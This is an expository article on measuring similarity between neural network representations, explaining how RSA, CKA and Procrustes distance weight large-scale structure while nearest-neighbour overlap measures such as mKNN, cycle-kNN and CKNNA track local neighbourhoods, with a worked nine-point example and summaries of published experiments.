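# Local versus global geometry in comparing neural network representations

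## Two representations of the same inputs, and what local and global mean

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per unit. This vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Running n inputs through the network therefore gives a cloud of n points for each layer, which is that layer's representation of the inputs. Researchers compare representations to find out, for example, whether two networks with different random starting weights organise their inputs alike after training, or whether a vision model organises pictures as the visual cortex does. They can also compare models that take different kinds of input. For a vision model and a language model, they show the first an image and the second its caption, and count the pair as a single input.

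There is no agreed way to measure how alike two such clouds are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) sets up the problem as a comparison of two tables of numbers, each with n rows, where the first has p₁ columns and the second p₂. Row 5 belongs to the same input in both tables, but each column is a unit, and nothing links the fifth unit of one network to the fifth unit of the other. The clouds therefore have no shared coordinate system in which to subtract one from the other. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to work out how the inputs lie relative to one another within each network, then compare the two sets of relations.

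This deals with the columns but leaves open which relations to compare. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) tabulates more than thirty measures. Different measures can give conflicting results on the same data. Khaous and Wisniewski attribute the lack of a winner after a decade to the absence of an outside standard. Nobody knows in advance how similar two networks are, so researchers can check a measure only against other measures, its own stability, or disturbances whose importance they have to argue for.

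The choice of inputs also matters, and no choice of measure corrects for it. Khaous and Wisniewski compared how well speech models and simple spectral features reproduced the known acoustic layout of vowels across fifteen languages. The gap between the two was 0.0545, but swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average.

### Distances, similarities and neighbours

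A distance matrix contains the distance between every two inputs in one representation. For three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the distances are 1, 2 and 3, with zeros on the diagonal. For n inputs, the matrix has n(n − 1)/2 distinct off-diagonal entries, so layers with different numbers of units give matrices of the same size. Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) and often use a measure other than straight-line distance, such as one minus a correlation.

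A similarity matrix, or Gram matrix, holds inner products instead. To get an entry, multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Distances follow from inner products by the rule

|x − y|² = x·x + y·y − 2 x·y.

For the points at 1 and 3 this gives 1 + 9 − 6 = 4, the square of their distance. So the Gram matrix determines the distance matrix, but the distance matrix determines the Gram matrix only once the origin is fixed. If all three points move ten units along the line, the inner product of the second and third rises from 3 to 143 while their distance stays at 2. Measures built on inner products therefore usually start by centring the cloud, which means subtracting the average point from every vector.

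An input's nearest neighbour is the other input at the smallest distance from it, and its k nearest neighbours are the k closest. The relation need not be mutual. Among points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the nearest neighbour of the point at 3 is the point at 1, whose nearest neighbour is the point at 0.

### Changes that should not count

Some differences between two clouds are accidents of bookkeeping. If one network stores its units in another order, nobody would want the score to drop. Beyond that, researchers usually want a measure to disregard three changes:

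- rotation (including reflection), which leaves all distances and angles as they were;
- a shift of the whole cloud, which leaves the distances as they were but not the inner products;
- uniform rescaling, which multiplies every distance by the same factor and so leaves each input's neighbours in the same order.

The technical word for disregarding a change is invariance.

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should also ignore invertible linear maps, which can stretch the cloud tenfold in one direction and squeeze it in another, as long as they don't flatten it in any direction. A decent argument for ignoring them is that the network's next layer typically begins with its own linear map, which could undo the stretch and leave the output unchanged.

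Kornblith and colleagues rejected that argument for two reasons. The first is a theorem about layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. If the n vectors in such a layer are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can carry them onto any other set of n independent vectors, so a measure that ignores all such maps gives every one of these representations the same score. Layers this wide are common in practice. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares vision and language models on 1,024 image–caption pairs, and the layers of large language models are commonly several thousand units wide. The second reason is the empirical finding that networks starting from different random weights develop similar directions of greatest spread, and therefore similar distances between inputs. A measure that ignores stretching discards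 this similarity. Kornblith and colleagues therefore settled on invariance to rotation and uniform rescaling, for data already centred.

An invariant measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change it ignores, even if that change matters. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors whose axes have a meaning, say from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the vectors destroys that meaning but leaves a rotation-invariant score unchanged. The way neighbours are chosen also affects which changes a measure ignores. Many studies pick neighbours by the angle between vectors (cosine similarity) rather than by distance. Shifting all the vectors can then change which ones are neighbours, because the angles are measured from the origin and the shift moves the vectors relative to it.

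### Three families

All-pairs measures, mainly representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole distance or Gram matrix of one representation with that of the other. Neighbour overlap (mKNN, for mutual k-nearest neighbours) is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, averaged over inputs. Topological measures compare the clusters, loops and enclosed voids that appear and disappear as one joins points at increasing distances.

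Other papers group the measures differently. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), for example, puts CKA and RSA in separate families because CKA works on the spectrum of the Gram matrix. For questions of scale, the two belong together because both use every pair of inputs.

The case for a separate family of topological measures rests on examples like one in *The topology of representational geometry* (Brown and Farivar, 2025). They sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops (around the hole and around the tube), and flattened them onto a ring, which has one. The distances before and after had a rank correlation of 0.986, so by RSA the two shapes are nearly the same representation. Two representations can therefore have almost perfectly correlated distances and still differ in shape. Whether that is a failure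 of RSA depends on whether the lost loop meant anything.

### Two distinctions that often run together

Work on drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions gave "local" and "global" a working definition. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, measured how locally faithful a drawing is by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that it preserves, and how globally faithful it is by the rank correlation between the distances before and after. On 15,500 artificial points in fifteen clumps, the two measures ranked two methods in opposite order. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest spread, preserved almost none of the neighbours but had a distance correlation of 0.85. The method t-SNE, which pulls each point towards its near neighbours, preserved 13% of them but had a distance correlation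 of only 0.51.

The difference between small and large scales may not fully explain that reversal, because the two scores also depend on different information. The neighbour score depends only on which points are close, while the distance score depends on how all the distances compare with one another.

You and colleagues make this complaint about comparisons of neural networks. The background is a claim by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues narrowed the claim to shared local neighbourhoods, after correcting the scores for chance agreement, because neighbour overlap kept its upward trend with model size and measures such as CKA largely lost theirs. You and colleagues object that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two respects at once, so the contrast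 cannot show which of them is responsible. They separate the two:

| | Which inputs are close or linked | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| **Small scale** | Does each input keep the same nearest neighbours? | Do shared neighbours lie at similar distances? |
| **Large scale** | Do the same pairs of inputs link the groups together? | Are the groups equally far apart? |

The objection seems logically right to me, and there was already a hint of it in the results of Gröger and colleagues, who found no convergence in the distances themselves, even between close neighbours. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) had earlier described the same two axes for brain recordings. One runs from full distances to a graph showing only which inputs are neighbours, and the other runs from sensitivity to small distances to sensitivity to large ones.

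The columns of the table are the ends of a range. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, fill in the middle. Two representations may agree on

1. the set of k nearest neighbours of each input;
2. the full ranking, for each input, of all the others by distance;
3. the ranking of all the distances in the table at once;
4. the distances up to a common factor;
5. the distances themselves.

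If no two distances in a table are equal, agreement at one step guarantees agreement at every earlier step, but not at later ones. Suppose every distance in a second network is the square root of the corresponding distance in the first (points with such distances exist, though they may need more dimensions). If one pair of inputs is 64 times as far apart as another pair in the first network, it is 8 times as far apart in the second. The order of the distances is the same, so every input has the same k nearest neighbours for any k, but this kind of change can lower CKA. Low CKA alone therefore doesn't prove that two networks differ in which inputs are close together, or even in which groups are far apart.

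"Global" has a further ambiguity. In the large-scale row, You and colleagues use the word for the links that connect the whole set of inputs. If three points lie at 0, 1 and 2 and three more at 8, 9 and 10, each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group, so a graph of those neighbours splits into two pieces. Any network that connects all six points must include a link across the gap, but the other four links in the shortest such network each have length 1. Shi and colleagues note that the shortest network always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, which makes it an odd stand-in for large-scale structure.

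Local structure is which inputs lie closest to a given input, and in what order. Global structure is the arrangement of distant groups of inputs relative to one another.

### Nine points on a line

A small example makes the conflict concrete. Nine inputs lie on a line in three clusters, A, B and C. Call this representation X. Two altered versions place the same nine inputs differently:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
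|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| **Y (shuffled copy)** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 60 | 63 | 61 |
| **Z (swapped copy)** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 20 | 21 | 23 |

In the shuffled copy Y, the second and third points of every cluster swap positions. The nearest neighbour of A1 changes from A2 to A3. The clusters stay where they were, and no distance between inputs in different clusters changes by more than 4.

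In the swapped copy Z, all nine within-cluster distances are the same as in X, but B and C have traded places. The distance from A1 to B1 goes from 20 to 60, and the distance from A1 to C1 goes from 60 to 20. B and C are still about 40 apart.

All three versions occupy the same nine positions and differ only in which input sits at each one, so the dots would look identical without labels. The usual invariances do not remove these differences. On a line, rotation, shift and rescaling amount to flipping, sliding and stretching, and no combination of those turns X into Y or Z.

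Suppose X, Y and Z are three representations of the same photographs of dogs, cats and lorries. X places the dogs nearer to the cats than to the lorries. Y keeps that arrangement of the groups but changes which dogs are closest to each other. Z keeps the dogs' positions relative to each other but puts the lorries next to them and the cats farthest away. Whether Y or Z is more like X depends on whether we compare global geometry (how the groups are arranged) or local geometry (which photographs within a group are close together).

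Someone who wants to retrieve the closest match to a photograph will probably choose Z. Lin and Kriegeskorte offer two more general reasons for discounting large distances, and both favour Z. First, moving two stimuli further apart doesn't help a system that can already tell them apart perfectly. Second, in a space with many dimensions, only one direction leads towards a given point but a great many lead away from it, so requiring two things to be far apart hardly constrains where they go. Large distances may therefore vary from one brain or network to the next without consequence. This is a hypothesis, and Kornblith and colleagues report similar distances across networks with different starting weights, which counts somewhat against it.

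Lin and Kriegeskorte also discount very small distances because measurement noise swamps them, which makes Y count as more similar to X. If the positions in X are uncertain by two or three units, the shuffle inside the clusters may be only noise. This argument suits brain scans better than networks, which normally return the same vector for the same input. For networks, the relevant variation is between training runs. If retraining X from a new random start would reorder the dogs anyway, their order in Y is not evidence of a real difference.

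## Why distance matrices and kernel alignment respond mainly to large-scale structure

RSA and CKA, the two main all-pairs measures, both score the shuffled copy Y as almost identical to X and the swapped copy Z as barely related to X. Working through the formulas pair by pair shows why, and is practical with only nine points.

### RSA: correlating two lists of distances

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA to neuroscience in 2008. The recipe is to list all n(n − 1)/2 distances in one representation, list the distances between the same pairs of inputs in the other, and correlate the two lists. The benchmark paper *ReSi* (2024) treats this as a template in which one function compares inputs within a representation and a second compares the two resulting tables. If the second function is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the score is

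r = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)(d′ᵢⱼ − d̄′) / √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)² × Σ (d′ᵢⱼ − d̄′)² ],

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between inputs i and j in the first representation, d̄ is the mean of all its distances, the primes mark the second representation, and each sum runs over all pairs.

Each pair adds the product of its two deviations from the mean to the top of the fraction. In X the mean distance is 30.5. Y and Z occupy the same nine positions, so they have the same mean, and the bottom of the fraction is 17,037 in every comparison. The top divides up as follows (entries rounded):

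| Pairs of inputs | Distances in X | X with itself | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 within clusters | 1 to 3 | 7,316 | 7,304 | 7,316 |
| 9 between A and B | 17 to 23 | 1,020 | 996 | −2,760 |
| 9 between B and C | 37 to 43 | 840 | 816 | 784 |
| 9 between A and C | 57 to 63 | 7,860 | 7,836 | −2,760 |
| **Sum** | | 17,037 | 16,953 | 2,581 |
| **Pearson RSA** | | 1 | 0.995 | 0.15 |

Reordering the inputs within every cluster lowers the total by 84 out of 17,037. Only 12 of the 84 come from pairs within a cluster, and the other 72 come from pairs in different clusters, whose distances also shift a little when inputs change places. The swap in Z lowers the total far more, because A–B pairs go from below the average distance to above it and A–C pairs go the other way, so their products turn negative. The score for Z stays above zero only because pairs within clusters still have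 positive products.

The Spearman version of RSA replaces each distance with its rank among all the distances before correlating. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, defines RSA this way. Ranking shrinks large gaps between distances and stretches small ones. In X, the distances 1 and 3 are six ranks apart, while 3 and 17 are only two ranks apart. The order inside clusters then counts for more than it does with raw distances, and the scores move closer together, to 0.94 for Y and 0.22 for Z.

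Ranking the distances doesn't remove the emphasis on large-scale structure, because it doesn't change the fact that most pairs join different clusters. In X, 27 of the 36 pairs do. With c clusters of m inputs each, the share of pairs that lie within a cluster is (m − 1)/(cm − 1), a little under 1/c. In the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, fewer than one pair in a thousand lies within a class.

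### CKA: comparing tables of inner products

CKA starts from the Gram matrices of the two centred clouds. Call them K and L. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ² ),

with the sums running over all entries. If each table is read as one long vector, this is the cosine of the angle between them, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) puts it. This is linear CKA, the usual version; a Gaussian kernel in place of the inner product adds an adjustable scale.

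*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) calls linear CKA and RSA closely related. Linear CKA compares centred Gram matrices, which can be computed from the table of squared distances by subtracting each entry's row and column means, adding back the overall mean, and multiplying by −½. So CKA also compares all pairwise distances, but it squares them first and corrects for each input's average distance, whereas RSA subtracts one average for the whole table.

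For points on a line, Kᵢⱼ is the product of the centred positions of inputs i and j, and CKA reduces to the squared correlation between positions in the two representations. The centred positions in X run from −28 for A1 to 35 for C3, and their squares add up to 5,614. The products of each input's centred positions in X and Y add up to 5,602, so CKA is (5,602/5,614)², or 0.996. For X and Z, the products add up to only 814, which gives a CKA of 0.02.

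Differences between the cluster averages account for 5,600 of the 5,614, and positions inside the clusters account for the other 14. Even completely scrambling the positions inside the clusters could hardly lower the score. The clusters also contribute unequally, because an input's influence depends on its distance from the centre of the cloud. Cluster B lies near the centre of X, so its three inputs account for only 138 of the 5,614, about 2.5%.

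### The directions of largest variance

With more than one dimension, it helps to split each cloud into its principal components, taken in order of spread and at right angles to one another. Let λᵢ be the variance of the first cloud along its i-th component, and uᵢ the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length one. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second cloud. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, use this form of linear CKA:

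CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √Σ λᵢ² × √Σ μⱼ² ).

The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is 1 if the two components order and space the inputs identically (or in mirror image), and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA weights each term by the product of the two components' variances, so a shared component with ten times the variance of another in both representations gets a hundred times the weight. If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both representations, CKA is close to (u₁·v₁)², and the other components have almost no effect on it.

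In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated that replacing a single component k with noise of the same variance, λₖ, lowers CKA with the original by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ². Measured scores closely followed this prediction in five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys.

In a variant of X, the cluster positions stay on the first axis, and the offsets inside the clusters (0, 1 and 3) move to a second axis at right angles to it. The first axis has a variance of 5,600 and the second 14, in the same units. Replacing the second axis with noise destroys all the order inside the clusters but, by the formula, lowers CKA by only about 0.000006.

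Sensitivity to variance can also produce a low score for networks that do the same thing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of hidden layers that lead to identical outputs at the next layer, but whose CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which goes to zero as M grows. For example, CKA has this value when two uncorrelated features have variances M and 1 in one network and 1 and M in the other. At M = 10, CKA is about 0.20, although both networks contain both features and the next layer can rescale them. Whether the score should be low depends on the old dispute over whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps, and anyone who thinks the relative size of features matters will accept it.

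### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes a different route. It centres both clouds, scales each to a total squared length of one, rotates one until it fits the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared gaps between matching points. With one row per input in the tables A and B, the result is

d² = 2 − 2s,

where s is the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. In the nine-point example no rotation improves the fit. Six inputs in Y sit 2 units from their places in X, which gives squared gaps of 24 in all. Six inputs in Z sit 40 units away, which gives 9,600. Dividing by 5,614 to allow for the scaling gives 0.004 for Y and 1.71 for Z, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2 the maximum. Procrustes distance thus agrees with RSA and CKA, because squaring the gaps gives large displacements most of the weight.

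However, s is more sensitive than CKA to small directions. Cloos and colleagues show that when noise replaces a component, s drops in proportion to that component's variance, while CKA drops in proportion to the variance squared. In the two-axis variant of X, s drops by 14/5,614, or 0.0025, which is 400 times the drop in CKA but still easy to miss.

On one of the monkey datasets, they also searched for representations with a given pair of Procrustes and CKA scores. High Procrustes similarity required high CKA, but high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

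### What the short distances contribute

People often call these measures global. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), for instance, uses linear CKA as a "global geometry descriptor". RSA's formula gives weight to distances far from the average, whether shorter or longer. In X, the nine shortest distances supply 43% of the 17,037, nearly as much as the nine longest. The common explanation for calling these measures global, that large distances dominate the score, is therefore slightly wrong for RSA.

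The imbalance can go much further. Suppose there are ten tight clusters of ten inputs, with every two clusters the same distance D apart (this needs at least nine dimensions). Of the 4,950 pairs, 450 lie within a cluster. Their distances are close to 0 and the rest are close to D, so the mean is about 10D/11. Pairs within a cluster deviate from the mean by about 10D/11, and pairs between clusters by about D/11. In units of D²/121, the squared deviations sum to 450 × 100 = 45,000 for the short distances and 4,500 × 1 = 4,500 for the long ones. The short distances therefore account for about 10/11 of the variance, although they make up only 1/11 of the pairs.

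Still, RSA barely depends here on the order inside a cluster. The short distances are all practically the same compared with D, so they reflect only which inputs share a cluster. All one hundred inputs could change places within their clusters and r would stay close to 1. But if one input from the first cluster swaps with one from the second, 18 of the 450 close pairs are no longer close, r drops to about 0.956, and CKA drops to 0.96. Swapping two whole clusters, which sharply lowered Z's score, has no effect here because all the clusters are equally far apart.

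The same is true in the original example. The short distances contribute 7,316 in X, but only 6 of that comes from differences among them. The rest comes from all of them being much shorter than average.

RSA and CKA therefore respond to whatever accounts for most of the variation in their tables. In data with well-separated groups, this is group membership and, if the groups are unequally spaced, their arrangement. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that, after the points inside one of two clusters are shuffled, CKA tends to 1 as the distance between the clusters grows. In data without such groups, both measures can depend mostly on variation that is not large-scale.

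### Deleting the small directions

The weighting would be harmless if low-variance directions held only noise. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the remaining representation with the original. They counted a measure as detecting the change once the dissimilarity exceeded that between networks trained from different random starts. To check what information remained, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews.

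| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds matching directions in two point clouds and depends much less on the variance along them. With CKA, the change did not exceed the threshold until only about 23 components were left. By then the classifier had lost more than half its advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so the low-variance directions contained usable information about the reviews.

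It is still unclear which measure is best. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts than between the seventh layer of one model and any other layer of that model. Giving weight to low-variance directions apparently makes a measure more sensitive to random differences between training runs. Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score tracked differences in classifier accuracy on a film-review task. When the representations differed in how many components had been removed, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for PWCCA. When they differed in layer depth, it was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.83 for PWCCA.

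*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18, an image classifier. CKA crossed the threshold after 99% of the components were deleted, representation topology divergence (RTD), one of the topological measures, after 96%, and the paper's own measure after 90.25%. At least in this test, RTD was only slightly more sensitive than CKA.

Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a brain recording, noting when each principal component of the recording appeared in the noise. When they used CKA to measure similarity, the largest component appeared first and smaller ones appeared only once the score was already high, much later than with Procrustes. For one recording, from monkeys attending to either the colour or the motion of dots, CKA came close to its maximum while a decoder still distinguished the two tasks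 less well from the adjusted noise than from the real recording. Random data with the same variances gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the variances cause this pattern.

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, made the opposite deletion, removing only the leading principal component of a representation, and CKA with the original fell to 0.27. By the eigenvalue formula, a CKA of 0.27 corresponds to that component holding about 93% of the sum of squared variances. Raju replicated the pattern with Procrustes distance.

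Raju also mentions a result in CKA's favour, which is that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over a range of decoding tasks. This average can be high even when the readouts agree poorly on one particular task, such as judging film reviews.

### Moving a few points, or a whole group

If variance sets the weight, a few points far from the rest can dominate the score. Suppose B2 in X moves very far to the right and the other eight inputs stay put. CKA between the old and new versions approaches 0.01 and Pearson RSA approaches −0.19, while Spearman RSA settles at 0.47. Ranking limits the effect because B2 is in only 8 of the 36 pairs and the order of the other 28 does not change. With n inputs, each input is in a fraction 2/n of the pairs, so moving one of 10,000 inputs would have a tiny effect on Spearman RSA.

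Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result about such moves. Take a centred cloud, leave a share ρ of its points in place and shift all the others by the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered cloud approaches

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [|m|² / q] × √P,

where m is the average of the points left in place, q is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and P is the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², a count of how many directions effectively share the variance. Once the gap is large enough, the altered cloud's Gram matrix records little except which points moved. The limit measures how strongly that division already showed in the original.

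Their first experiment used 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with sides of length 1 and centres 1.1 apart. They then moved every point in one cube away from the other cube by the same amount. Distances within each cube stayed the same, but CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the distance between the cubes grows.

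The starting point matters here, so this is not simply a case of CKA ignoring local structure. Before the move, the gap between the cubes accounted for only about 0.4% of the total variance, and nearly all of the variance came from inside them. After a long move, nearly all of it came from the gap. CKA was therefore comparing a similarity matrix dominated by variation within the cubes with one dominated by the gap between them. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, also found that CKA fell as they moved two uniform clusters further apart.

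In their second experiment, Davari and colleagues used a real image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. They took the last hidden layer's vectors for 10,000 images and shifted a group of them in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted vectors dropped towards zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's vector also lowered the score, but the vector had to move much farther.

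Davari and colleagues argue that two representations are alike in a meaningful way if the same boundaries separate their classes with the same margins. This is persuasive for someone who only wants to know whether classes can be told apart, but less so for someone interested in the geometry, since the distances between groups did change. They also acknowledge that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications.

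A further experiment in the same paper suggests that training can change CKA scores by moving a subset of the points. A network was retrained to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs fixed. Retraining could raise or lower the scores between all layers, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% or 85.4%. In a plot of the representation of a network with raised scores, a set of points from one class had moved away from all the others, although the training objective did not specify this movement.

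In 2026, Soares and colleagues tested how outliers affect CKA by displacing 2% of the points in random directions, first in an artificial cloud of 1,000 points and then among 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. In both cases, CKA fell close to zero as the displacement grew, even though the other 98% of the points had not moved. As an alternative to CKA, they propose counting how often two representations agree on whether input a lies closer to b than to c. About 94% of such triplets in the artificial cloud contain no displaced point, so this score could not fall much below 0.94 however far the outliers were moved.

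### Dominant inputs in trained networks

Trained networks can also have outliers that nobody added on purpose. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computed CKA between every pair of layers in large image classifiers and found long runs of consecutive layers with high CKA between them, a pattern known as block structure. In those layers, the first principal component explained most of the variance and changed little from one layer to the next. Removing that component eliminated most of the block structure.

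Nguyen and colleagues traced this component to a small group of images. In ResNet-164 networks trained on CIFAR-10, most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. Those few looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same network. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block structure in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

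Plain blue images produced even larger responses in the network that favoured blue, which supports the view that background colour was responsible. The high CKA between layers therefore reflected a real but narrow similarity in how strongly they responded to a certain colour.

In 2025, Islam and colleagues reproduced the block structure in a ResNet-50 using ordinary CKA. The block structure largely disappeared when they restricted the comparison to each input's nearest neighbours.

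CKA also tracks a few leading principal components in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) measured CKA between neighbouring layers in two sizes of the chat model LLaMA-2, and separately measured how well the top three principal components matched across the same layers. In the larger model, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.88 to 0.94 on five datasets. In the smaller model, it was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets but 0.41 on the fifth, where adding a fourth component raised it to 0.79. The first component hardly changed between neighbouring layers, so most of the variation in CKA came from the second and third.

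A score that depends on three components can still be useful. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models, put the original layers back a few at a time, and measured how much performance dropped. Replacing the layers that had the lowest CKA with their neighbours before fine-tuning tended to do the most harm. In the smaller LLaMA-2 chat model, the rank correlations between CKA and the drop in performance were between −0.84 and −0.88.

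Researchers now sometimes remove the dominant directions before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies how small changes to a prompt affect the layers of language models, first drops the five highest-variance units from both tables. This protects the score from a few extreme units but assumes that they hold nothing of interest. Liu and colleagues' results make that assumption risky for high-variance components, and the choice of five could affect the answer.

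Two networks can also get a high overall score while representing a minority of inputs differently. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization, a setting in which CKA is usually above 0.9. It scored each input by taking the input's row in each network's Gram matrix, which lists its similarity to all the other inputs, and computing the cosine between the two rows. On average, about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks classified these images differently more often than the rest, and inputs with low scores had fewer nearest neighbours in common between them.

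## What nearest-neighbour overlap measures and what it ignores

Neighbour overlap ranks each point's neighbours by distance and counts how many of the nearest ones two representations share. In the nine-point example, X overlaps perfectly with the swapped copy Z and not at all with the shuffled copy Y, the opposite of the RSA and CKA results.

1. Pick an input i and rank the other n − 1 inputs by their distance from it in the first representation.
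2. Keep the k nearest and call this set N(i).
3. Do the same in the second representation to get N′(i).
4. Count the inputs that are in both sets and divide by k.
5. Repeat for every input and average the results.

In symbols,

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

With k = 1, an input scores 1 if its nearest neighbour is the same in both representations and 0 otherwise. For cluster A, the nearest neighbours are:

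| | In X | In Y | In Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | A2 | A3 | A2 |
| **A2** | A1 | A3 | A1 |
| **A3** | A2 | A1 | A2 |

Clusters B and C repeat the pattern. No input has the same nearest neighbour in X and Y, so their overlap is 0. Every input has the same one in X and Z, so their overlap is 1. (The zero depends on k: with k = 2, Y also scores 1.)

The "mutual" in mKNN can be misleading. mKNN measures how much an input's lists of nearest neighbours in the two representations overlap. It does not require two points to be among each other's nearest neighbours, which is how the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) defines mutual nearest neighbours.

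### Jaccard overlap, cycle-kNN and CKNNA

Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the two sets' union, |N(i) ∪ N′(i)|, instead of by k. If two networks share 5 of an input's 10 neighbours, the union has 15 members, so the Jaccard score is 0.33 and the mKNN score is 0.5. For a single input, the two scores always rise and fall together, but their averages over many inputs can rank two pairs of networks differently. Suppose one pair shares all ten neighbours for half the inputs and none for the other half, while a second pair shares six of ten for every input. The first pair averages 0.5 on both measures. The second has a higher mKNN score, 0.6, but a lower Jaccard score, 6/14 or 0.43. The version a paper used is worth checking, since Huh and colleagues describe their measure as intersection over union in one table, but their formula divides by k.

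Cycle-kNN tests whether a round trip returns to its starting point. From input i, go to one of its k nearest neighbours in the second representation, then to one of that input's k nearest neighbours in the first. The score is the share of inputs for which at least one such trip leads back to i:

cycle-kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ i ∈ N(j) for at least one j ∈ N′(i) ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Gröger and colleagues call this stricter than mKNN, but the nine points are a counterexample. At k = 1, X and Y have a cycle-kNN of 1/3, although they share no neighbours. From A2, the nearest neighbour in Y is A3, and A3's nearest neighbour in X is A2. X also scores only 2/3 against itself, because the trip from A3 goes to A2 and then to A1. A cycle-kNN below 1 therefore doesn't prove that two representations differ.

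The cycle-kNN score can also depend on the order of the two representations. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that the score is symmetric at k = 1 if nearest neighbours are unique, because every successful trip from i through j is also a successful trip from j through i when the order is reversed. For k of 2 or more, the paper gives an example that scores 5/6 in one order and 1/2 in the other.

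CKNNA, short for centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, restricts CKA to neighbours. Let K̄ and L̄ be the two Gram matrices after subtracting each row's mean. Huh and colleagues define

CKNNA = S(K, L) / √[ S(K, K) × S(L, L) ],

where S(K, L) is the sum of K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ over the pairs in which j is among i's k nearest neighbours in both representations. S(K, K) and S(L, L) each use the neighbours in one representation only. Replacing every product with 1 turns S(K, L) into the number of shared neighbours and the denominator into nk, which gives mKNN again. Gröger and colleagues select the neighbour pairs before centring rather than after, so the two published formulas need not give the same number.

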